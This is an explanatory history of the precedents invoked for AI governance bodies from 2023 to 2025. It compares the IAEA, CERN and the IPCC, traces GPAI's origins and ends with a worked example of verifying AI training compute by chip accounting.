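# Historical precedents behind the AI governance institutions of 2023 to 2025

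## The older institutions, and how to tell whether one served as a model

Between 2023 and 2025, governments created the first group of public institutions devoted to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They founded national institutes to test AI systems, met at several summits, commissioned an international report on AI safety, agreed on a code of conduct and a human rights treaty, opened talks between the United States and China, and gave the United Nations a scientific panel on AI. Officials and commentators explained most of these by comparing them with a precedent, meaning an older institution, treaty or practice.

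The comparisons that drew the most attention in 2023 are a poor guide to the institutions that followed. In May of that year, three founders of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency). UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea in June, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). Others wanted a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*, traced that idea to a proposal he had made in 2017. CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, dates its own use of the phrase to 2018 on its page *CERN for AI*.

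By the end of 2025, no worldwide body had the power to inspect a company's AI systems, and no group of states had founded a joint AI laboratory by treaty. The institutions that had formed were closer to the "regime complex" forecast in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of overlapping institutions rather than a single one. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) still recommended the IAEA and the UN's climate science panel as references for AI. Explaining why governments followed some precedents and not others requires a way to tell when they followed one at all.

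### The IAEA, CERN and the IPCC

The IAEA dates from 1957 and had 182 member states in September 2026. According to the IAEA's *History*, it grew out of US President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" address, and its job is to promote nuclear technology and to keep its own assistance from being used for military purposes. People cite it for its inspections, but these are weaker than its reputation suggests. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the agency can look for secret nuclear facilities and report what it finds to the UN Security Council, but cannot itself act against a state.

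Twelve European states signed the convention establishing CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, in 1953, and it took effect on 29 September 1954. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25. The founders wanted to rebuild European science after the war, slow the emigration of scientists and get former enemies working together. People cite CERN as a precedent because its members pursued these aims by pooling their resources in one particle physics laboratory.

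Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the Environment Programme, created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It is the standard example of scientific assessment, a structured review of existing research written to inform policy. The IPCC does no research itself. Volunteer experts assess the published papers, and governments take part in the review. The panel has 195 members, but a White House memorandum of 7 January 2026 announced that the United States would leave. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains that leaving a UN body means ending participation or funding.

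A government could agree to "an IAEA", meaning inspectors, without agreeing to "a CERN", meaning a shared laboratory, or the reverse. The institutions also differ legally. The IAEA and CERN were each created by a treaty, which binds the states that join it, while the IPCC has no treaty of its own and its reports are not binding.

Some treaties are framework conventions, which set general duties and leave the detail to national law or later agreements. The best known is the UN climate convention of 1992, which Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, describes as the legal framework for cooperation on climate change. Soft law consists of written commitments that states or companies adopt without binding themselves legally. Verification means that others check whether a party is doing what it agreed to do, as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear material.

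"Frontier AI" is the newest and least settled of these terms. It usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a narrower meaning that covers only highly capable models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Some systems always fit the broad meaning, but the narrower one requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is before any rule applies to it.

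### What governments built

The last column of the table gives the comparison most familiar from public debate. Its familiarity does not prove that anyone used it when designing the institution.

| Date | Institution | Form | Precedent usually named |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Soft law | The AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 2019 |
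| November 2023 | AI summit at Bletchley Park, with successors in Seoul (May 2024) and Paris (February 2025) | Meetings that issue soft law | UN climate conferences |
| From November 2023 | National AI safety institutes, first in the United Kingdom and the United States | Government bodies, mostly without power to regulate | For the British institute, the UK's COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce |
| May 2024 (interim), January 2025 (first full edition) | International AI Safety Report | Scientific assessment | IPCC |
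| May 2024 | United States–China talks on AI in Geneva | Diplomatic talks | Cold War hotlines and arms control talks |
| May 2024 (adopted), September 2024 (opened for signature) | Council of Europe convention on AI | Framework convention | The Council's data protection convention of 1981 |
| February 2025 | European Commission plan for AI "gigafactories" | Funding programme | CERN |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel on AI | Body created by a General Assembly resolution | IPCC |

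The IAEA drew much attention in 2023, but it is not the usual comparison for any of these institutions. CERN is the usual comparison for one, a plan to pay for computing centres, and the IPCC is for two. Several of the other precedents were hardly discussed outside government in 2023.

### Model, justification and label

An official who says that a new body is "like" an old one can mean different things. The old body may have been a model, meaning that the designers used its features in the new one. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a clear case, although its precedent is a body of law rather than an agency. Hatz notes that the Act draws on risk management from product safety law. The Act also borrows details, such as requiring makers of high-risk AI systems to use the same CE mark that other manufacturers put on toys and lifts.

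A speaker can also cite a precedent to win support, whether or not it affects the design. In July 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen was asking the European Parliament for a second term as Commission president, she promised a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* quotes this line in support of its own, more detailed plan. CERN could not have shaped the council's design, because the council didn't have one yet, but the comparison reminded her listeners that Europe had once done something large and successful by acting together.

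A precedent serves as a label when people borrow an older institution's name but not its main features. The gigafactories seem to be an example. In February 2025 the Commission described them as akin to a CERN for AI, but it planned several large computing centres funded jointly by public and private investors, whereas CERN is an intergovernmental laboratory established by treaty. These categories overlap, since a label is often also a justification, and a justification can become a model if the people who later write the rules take it seriously.

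In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong argued that leaders use historical analogies to process information and choose between options, as well as to justify policies. He studied the American decisions of 1965 to intervene in Vietnam, which officials repeatedly discussed by comparison with earlier events, mainly Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. Khong concluded that these three analogies can account for the choices Washington made. He also drew on cognitive psychology to explain why policymakers so often use analogies badly, so an analogy that guided a decision may still have been a poor one.

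### Evidence of influence

Khong wrote 27 years after the events, using interviews with senior officials and recently declassified documents. Nobody has a comparable archive for the AI institutions of 2023 to 2025, so the case for influence has to rest on evidence that is already public, some of which is much stronger than the rest.

Statements by the designers are useful if they were made during the design. A drafter who explains, while the text is still being drafted, that a rule follows IPCC practice is describing a design choice. A minister who mentions the IPCC at the launch may do so only because the audience knows the name, and a memoir written years later has the further problem that its author knows how things turned out.

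If two documents share an unusual phrase, or two bodies share an odd sequence of review stages, coincidence is unlikely, though both may have copied from a third source. Shared staff or a shared host organisation can also carry influence without anyone announcing it. People who have run one treaty body tend to run the next in much the same way, and a new institute inside an old agency starts with that agency's contracts, habits and lawyers. On its own, a shared host shows only that the precedent was available to the designers, so it is strongest as evidence when there is also a copied procedure.

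Resemblance alone is weak evidence that one institution was modeled on another. Bodies with the same task often look alike because there are few ways to do it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an expert Commission on Frontier AI and listed the IPCC as a possible model, alongside the UN-backed panel on biodiversity and the panel that assesses ozone science under the Montreal Protocol. All of them convene experts to review research. An AI panel that did the same would resemble all of them, so the resemblance would not show which ones, if any, its founders had studied.

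Judging each feature separately also helps. The agency that OpenAI described in 2023 would inspect AI systems, and the IAEA was a model for that feature because it also carries out inspections. The proposed agency would also "place restrictions on degrees of deployment". The IAEA has no such power over states, so for this feature the proposal borrowed only the IAEA's name.

A precedent can also influence designers who study it and decide to avoid it. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many used it as a warning. The most common example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A precedent may therefore have had a large influence on an institution that looks nothing like it, and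 only a record of the designers' reasoning could show this.

### Whether a precedent fits

A precedent can influence a design and still be the wrong one to follow. The standard guide to judging whether a precedent fits is *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who had watched American governments go straight from a half-remembered episode to a decision. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes their remedy. Decision-makers first sort their beliefs about the present situation into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody offers an analogy, they list the similarities and differences. May's rule of thumb was that a group with fewer than three of each needed to keep talking.

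Neustadt and May's model of good practice was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when John F. Kennedy's advisers raised several historical parallels and tested them. Comparing an American air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy against a sudden strike, while parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade dropped out of the discussion. Neustadt and May supported Harry Truman's initial decision to send troops to Korea in 1950 but criticised the false analogies he drew, according to The New York Review of Books. A sound decision therefore doesn't prove that the analogy behind it was sound. Neustadt and May also warned against relying on any single analogy, a point the political scientist Alexander George emphasised.

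May's method is easy to apply to the IAEA. The likenesses that Hatz found in the literature include civilian and military uses for the same technology, possible harm to whole societies, and rivalry between great powers. Guterres (2023), who supports the idea, provided three differences in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that powerful AI models were already available to the public, that AI tools can move around the world leaving very little trace, and that private companies lead the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. Three likenesses and three differences are enough for May's method. In the same speech, Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body and suggested the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC as models.

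The differences are grounds for rejecting only part of the comparison with the IAEA. Software that moves without trace is a serious problem for inspectors who have to account for physical material, but it has little bearing on the other half of the IAEA's mission, which is to spread the peaceful benefits of a technology. Critics nonetheless cited the differences to reject the comparison outright, as Afina and Lewis (2023) did in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, within weeks of OpenAI's proposal.

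Neustadt and May also wanted decision-makers to trace an issue back through time. A comparison between a new AI body and the IAEA depends on which period of the IAEA's history is used. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's first inspection rules, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Today's agency is the result of more than sixty years of additions.

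The same differences matter less for the IPCC as a model. A panel that reviews published research does not need to track software across borders, and its work is easier when powerful models are publicly available, since outside scientists can study them. The remaining problem is that private companies dominate the field, so such a panel can assess only what those companies, or the people who test their systems, make public.

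## 2017 to 2022: a climate-style panel is proposed and the Global Partnership on AI is built

Five years before the Bletchley summit, Canada and France tried to create an AI counterpart to the IPCC. By June 2020 their effort had led to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which had a secretariat at the OECD and retained few of the IPCC's features. The founders of the 2023 institutions could therefore learn from a recent attempt in their own field that involved many of the same governments.

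### The panel that Canada and France proposed

On 7 June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Quebec, Canada and France called for an international study group on AI in their *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The group would work independently, share research results and become "a global point of reference". Its members would be government experts and recognised experts from science, industry and civil society, supported by a small permanent staff. The statement does not mention the IPCC.

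The French president made that comparison five months later, at a UN forum on internet governance in Paris. Macron (2018), in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, promised to "create an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence". He wanted it to have a large scope and to work with civil society and technology innovators as well as scientists. The OECD would help with innovation, and UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, would help with the ethical reflection that he said a genuine IPCC for AI required.

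In December 2018 the two countries announced a mandate for what they now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. According to the mandate published on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, the panel would write reports and assessments when its members asked for them, set up working groups, and look for gaps in the work of other organisations. It would examine AI from six perspectives, including economic transformation, geopolitics and cultural diversity. Possible themes included data privacy and the future of work.

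Draft papers set out the panel's structure. The French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes an annual high-level meeting to set strategy, an annual plenary of experts, and a steering committee of states, companies, scientists and civil society groups. Participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds a review of the arrangement within three years of launch.

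The design was still open when Macron spoke, but he cited the IPCC without singling out any of its procedures. Most of the features he described differed from the IPCC's. Only governments are members of the IPCC, and it produces assessments in a regular cycle, whereas the AI panel would have included companies on its steering committee and reported on request. The planners seem to have used the IPCC mainly as a justification. The only thing they clearly took from it was the idea that an international body should assess the research.

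### The American objection

France chaired the G7 in 2019 and hoped to bring the other members into the proposed panel, as its digital affairs minister, Cédric O, said in the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Six of the seven countries agreed to go ahead, but the United States refused. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes the refusal as a veto. The negotiations then moved to the OECD.

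The White House considered the panel unnecessary bureaucracy that could hold back AI development, according to the trade publication Biometric Update, which was summarising a Wired report. O replied that there was "a common consensus but for one country", although he had some sympathy with the worry about slowing down American companies. The objection looks excessive because the panel could not regulate anything, but the draft commitment to "advance" the panel's conclusions may have given American officials some reason to fear that its advice would turn into rules.

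Others worried, conversely, that governments and companies would have too much say. In August 2019, *Nature* published *International AI ethics panel must be independent*, which called for the panel to be supported and shielded from undue influence.

In October 2019 Macron announced that a Global Partnership on AI would have centres of expertise in Paris and Montréal and a secretariat at the OECD. The OECD was a convenient host because Macron had wanted its support from the start and the United States had endorsed its AI Principles that May.

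The United States agreed to join on 28 May 2020, the last G7 country to do so. It cited the threat from China, according to a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, had discussed the dispute with O and now praised the partnership as "a first of its kind global organisation". Macron had announced the new structure seven months earlier, so it alone cannot have changed American minds. Rivalry with China probably did more, though the negotiators may also have made unpublished concessions.

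Axios (2025) reported that Kratsios, back in the White House, told a UN debate in September 2025 that the administration rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". His two positions are compatible because GPAI could study and recommend but did not control anyone.

### What GPAI kept and what it dropped

GPAI began work on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union as founding members. Its stated aim, Science|Business reported, was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy". The founders presented it as the fulfilment of the 2018 proposal, writing in *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* (reposted by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore) that the launch "crowns two years of work". The Montréal centre supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance. The Paris centre, run by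 the French computer science institute Inria, supported those on commercialisation and the future of work.

| Feature | Panel proposed in 2018 and 2019 | GPAI from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Analysing and assessing AI at members' request | Research and practical projects |
| Experts | From government, science, industry and civil society | From the same groups, in four working groups |
| Role of governments | Annual high-level meeting, plus seats on a mixed steering committee | Council of members, plus seats on a mixed steering committee |
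| Output | Reports and assessments to guide policy | Project reports, recommendations and an annual summit |

The arrangements for experts and governments hardly changed. Canada and France had planned from the beginning to mix officials, companies and scientists, so American pressure does not explain why GPAI did so. The work itself changed more. GPAI's experts took on separate projects, such as recommendations to governments in 2021 on using AI against climate change. They did not regularly assess AI research as a whole, which was the feature that had most resembled the IPCC.

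Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, co-chaired GPAI's group on responsible AI. Science|Business called him the new body's star recruit and reported hopes that his presence would give it immediate credibility. Darpan Magazine (2020) described GPAI's first summit, held online from Montréal that December, as the latest step in a "slow march" towards international cooperation.

GPAI's membership later grew to 29 and never included China, so it could represent a group of like-minded governments but not the world. In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD combined their work on AI under the GPAI name, with 44 member countries. This was a small change because the OECD had always housed GPAI's secretariat, and it reduced duplication between the two bodies, which had been doing similar work for many of the same governments.

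### Scholars look to trade, finance and the environment

Some academics working on the same problem were more ambitious. Earlier in 2018, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith 2018), by a legal scholar and a computer scientist, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would discuss AI policy, set standards and perhaps one day regulate. The paper took its broad view of soft law from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who count rules as soft if they are non-binding, if they are imprecise, or if no third party interprets and enforces them. GPAI was soft in all three ways.

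Erdélyi and Goldsmith compared hard and soft arrangements on six trade-offs and found reasons for both on two of them. Violations of AI rules would be difficult to detect and states would be tempted to cheat, which favoured binding commitments and a body able to enforce them. But nobody could foresee what the technology would do, and its military uses would make governments reluctant to hand over decisions. The other four trade-offs all favoured a soft start: control of information, the effort of negotiating, the size of the administration, and whether the organisation would manage routine business or uncertainty. Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought a strong organisation would suit the task better in the long run, but that states would not yet agree to one.

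Erdélyi and Goldsmith's precedents show that a soft start can turn out in three ways. The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors coordinate their rules, has stayed informal and succeeded. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gradually became the World Trade Organization (WTO). In chemical weapons control, an informal club of states called the Australia Group works alongside a formal, treaty-based organisation. These cases make a soft start look workable, but they give no way to predict which path an AI body would take, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith left that open.

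When Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) revised the proposal in May 2020, they no longer insisted on a new organisation. Several had appeared since their first version, and they argued that adding another could do harm if an existing one could take the role. The OECD had a long record of setting standards but did not represent the whole world. UNESCO was more global, but its AI project was about ethics. Three weeks before GPAI's launch, they found little clarity about its structure, mandate or relationship to other organisations.

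Cihon and colleagues asked whether a single global institution should govern AI at all. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree, with trade highly centralised under the WTO and environmental policy spread over hundreds of agreements. They drew six considerations from the record of these and other regimes.

Two considerations favour a central body. The first is power. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without a central body, policies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. The second consideration is cost, since poorer states and civil society groups struggle to attend many separate meetings.

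One argument Cihon and colleagues give against centralisation is that large institutions are slow to build and hard to change. In 1947, it took 19 countries eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut. The round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of having more parties, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property. There is also a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators kept the legal obligations in the 2015 Paris climate agreement light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States soon announced that it would leave.

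The last two considerations, forum shopping and policy coordination, could favour either side. Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever institution suits you. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, which they eventually moved from the UN's trade and development body to the WTO. But campaigners also did it when they moved the landmine issue out of a stalled UN process and obtained a ban. Separate bodies sometimes coordinate without a central authority, as the many trade agreements did before they came together in the WTO, but that took decades.

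Cihon and colleagues concluded that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They advised watching whether existing bodies conflicted, cooperated and filled gaps before creating a new one. Their cases illustrate each consideration but do not measure how much it matters, so the evidence supports little more than the advice to wait.

The history of GPAI fits parts of this analysis. Its sponsors changed forum when they could not get what they wanted from the G7, and the United States joined a body that required very little of its members. But the trade-off between membership and strictness explains less than it first appears to, because the panel first proposed would also have required little.

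### GPAI and the founders of 2023

Cihon and colleagues also trace how one design can pass through several institutions. The Montreal Protocol took its approach to targets and timetables from a treaty on air pollution, and the Kyoto Protocol then followed Montreal's. If GPAI had influenced the institutions of 2023 in this way, their founders might be expected to mention it.

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders told ministers to begin discussions on generative AI in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI, which gave GPAI a supporting role in a G7 project. That October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed an expert panel to report on the science of AI and chose the IPCC as his precedent, as Macron had in 2018. In these statements, neither the G7 leaders nor Sunak used GPAI's successes or failures to justify a design choice.

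People may instead have passed on what they learned at GPAI. Bengio, who knew at first hand how GPAI's working groups operated, went on to chair the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Sunak's proposal. The report assesses research and has a much narrower subject than GPAI's, and both features could be lessons from GPAI. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had already turned governments' attention to the most capable systems, and Sunak could have taken the idea of an assessment directly from the IPCC.

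## 2023: the call for an atomic energy agency for AI

The best-known institutional proposal of 2023, an AI counterpart to the IAEA, had little to do with GPAI. Between April and July, two AI researchers, three founders of OpenAI and the UN secretary-general all suggested one, and newspapers reported that the British prime minister was considering the idea too. OpenAI's founders wanted inspectors for the most powerful systems, while most of the others wanted some kind of world agency and mentioned the IAEA as a possible model.

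### Who asked for what

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Anka Reuel made the first of these calls in April, in The Economist essay *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. They worried mainly about near-term harms such as cybercrime, election misinformation and newly designed toxins. The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI* summarises their two precedents as the IAEA, which has inspection rights, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a milder example in which a global agency advises states. Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, also picked out this choice between the IAEA and "a softer kind of model". Marcus and Reuel therefore left open the main question about their proposal, which was whether the agency could demand entry to laboratories or would only give advice. Reason Foundation's *An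 international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* criticised the proposal and warned of governments monitoring how people use AI and punishing unapproved uses.

In May, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a much more specific proposal for an agency with authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could track computing and energy use to find such projects. They suggested that companies begin by adopting parts of the system voluntarily and that individual countries follow. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave national governments to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The three founders thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would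 not have covered anything OpenAI then sold.

Guterres took up the idea on 12 June, at a press briefing about disinformation. According to *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive had recently attended a meeting of his senior managers, so the proposal probably reached him directly. He said he would be "favourable" to an agency inspired by the IAEA but that only member states could create it. When a journalist asked him to expand, he praised the IAEA as a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He did not mention inspections. He also argued that fixed rules for fast-moving technologies would probably be out of date the next day, and he preferred a continuous process of making soft law.

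In a speech to the Security Council in July 2023, Guterres called for a body that would gather expertise, help countries benefit from AI and run "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". Such a body could work with or without inspectors. Guterres used the IAEA more to justify creating a new agency than as a model for its design.

Rishi Sunak's interest is harder to establish, because it became public through reports of what his office was considering. Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023) summarised a Times story about a possible global AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA. Days later, Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* described a three-part plan for his visit to Washington: an AI summit in Britain, a watchdog similar to the IAEA, and an international research body under the auspices of CERN. The former chancellor Sajid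 Javid thought the IAEA and CERN models complementary, according to Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator*, but only the summit went ahead.

### Forty years to strong inspections

Before creating the IAEA, governments considered a far more powerful body. Two years before OpenAI's proposal, the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied that episode for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They describe how a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up a plan for the US State Department in early 1946. The experts thought inspections alone could not work. They wanted a UN authority to own all the world's fissionable raw material and to carry out every dangerous activity itself, in facilities spread across several countries, so that no state would gain a decisive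 advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would transfer its bombs to the authority in stages.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the UN talks, changed the plan before presenting it that June. He moved mining and refining to private industry, demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. His plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal secrets before the United States gave up anything important, and the Americans could have stopped at that point with little loss. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states destroying all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, at a time when only the United States had any.

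In December, ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then both superpowers were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case. Its most useful lesson for AI may be about who makes concessions first, because a leading country will want others to open up before it gives anything away, and the others will want the reverse. The case also shows that officials can adopt radical ideas as policy. But in 1946 a world war had just ended, and people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a future technology may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control it.

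President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, which led to the IAEA, was more modest, because states would keep their own nuclear programmes. The IAEA's Statute took nearly three years to negotiate and entered into force on 29 July 1957. It gives inspectors access "at all times" to all the places, data and people they need. But a state that joins the agency must still consent to inspections separately, usually by signing an agreement with it, as Rockwood (2013) explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the IAEA first applied safeguards in 1959, at a Japanese research reactor, and carried out its first inspection in 1962, when inspectors checked the design of a small reactor in Norway.

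Inspections became widespread through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, and in return the treaty promised them access to civil nuclear technology. Exporting countries reinforced this bargain with a "trigger list", first drawn up in 1971, of materials and equipment that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards.

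The system still had a large gap because inspectors mostly checked what a state had chosen to declare. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member, and two years later it found North Korea in breach of its agreement, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021). The agency responded with a reform programme that led to the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. The Arms Control Association describes this as a shift from counting known material to building a complete picture of a state's nuclear activities, with authority to visit undeclared sites. NPT members do not have to accept the protocol.

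The inspections people had in mind in 2023 took 13 years to become a general obligation for states without nuclear weapons, and 40 years to extend to hidden sites. OpenAI's founders thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. An AI agency would also need something to offer countries in exchange for inspections. Civil nuclear technology was scarce and a few governments controlled it, whereas anyone with an internet connection can use AI models. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to reactors and fuel, because countries want them and few can make them.

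### How safeguards work

A government that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement gives the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material and facilities, with design information for each facility. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that the agency then checks whether the list is correct and complete. Each facility keeps accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what remains. Inspectors compare those accounts with the government's reports, measure the material, and install seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits. Under an Additional Protocol, inspectors can also visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples, according to an IAEA overview.

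Nobody can account for every gram, so the agency needs to know how large a discrepancy matters. It uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the physicist Edwin Lyman, who explains that people commonly understand it as enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, assuming the state had already built and tested the equipment. The figures below come from the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

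| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

How often inspectors need to visit depends partly on how long it would take to turn the material into weapon components. Plutonium metal needs frequent checks because a thief could use it within days, whereas inspectors would have months to notice a loss of low-enriched uranium. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* describes the overall aim as "timely detection", a more modest goal than prevention. If the agency finds a violation, it can report it and suspend its assistance to the state.

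These checks are also uneven. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the IAEA's conclusions covered only material in selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. The IAEA therefore inspects least in the countries with the largest arsenals. OpenAI proposed an agency that would inspect the leading developers, most of which are in the United States and China. An AI agency built like the real IAEA would be better at keeping other countries from catching up than at restraining the leaders.

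### A worked example: 50,000 chips

The same procedure can be applied to AI with invented but realistic figures. Suppose governments require inspection of any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a country declares a data centre with 50,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the centre performs 2 × 10¹⁹ a second, and a run at the threshold takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

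For the declaration, the operator lists the serial number of every chip and describes each large training run it plans. For the accounting, an agency compares the list with the manufacturers' sales records. Inspectors then visit and ask to see some of the chips. If the operator has secretly moved 5,000 chips, a tenth of the total, a random check of 44 serial numbers has a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. The hidden chips would need about 19 months, the equivalent of a conversion time, to complete a run at the threshold, so an annual visit would probably catch the diversion in time. So far, the nuclear procedure transfers rather well.

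It starts to fail when the threshold moves. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If they cut the computing needed to a tenth, the hidden chips could train the model in 58 days, and an annual inspection would come far too late. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would bring more and more ordinary users under inspection.

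Counting chips also does not show what they are being used for. An operator could declare that a cluster was answering customers' questions and use it to train a forbidden model without moving anything. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because a state can put undeclared uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium, but that leaves physical traces. Inspectors can also detect the removal of 8 kg of plutonium by checking a store's inventory, but an inventory check would not detect the copying of a trained model, because the original stays in place.

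Finally, the example assumes that the manufacturers' records are complete. Smuggled chips and chips from undeclared factories would not appear in them, so the agency would be carefully checking an incomplete list, as the IAEA was before 1991.

### Can anyone verify an AI agreement?

In 2023, Afina and Lewis argued that nuclear weapons need special materials with measurable signatures, whereas AI is software with general uses, and that open-source models make it even harder to contain. They concluded that IAEA-style verification "would therefore not work for AI". Their objection is right about finished models but weaker against inspecting the computing used for training, because training requires large numbers of physical chips and a few companies make most of the advanced ones.

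In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips are doing. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors could later take snapshots from a sample of chips and test whether they matched the record. Shavit also wanted to monitor the supply chain so that nobody could stockpile large numbers of untracked chips. The scheme answers the objection about hidden uses, provided the chips' security can withstand a government determined to break it.

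*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, examines how verification of nuclear arms control worked in practice. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. The preparation would include developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing confidential information, and building an initial, incomplete verification system that governments could extend quickly if they later wanted to. The history of the IAEA supports the second recommendation, since the agency already had inspectors and agreements when the case of Iraq showed that they were inadequate.

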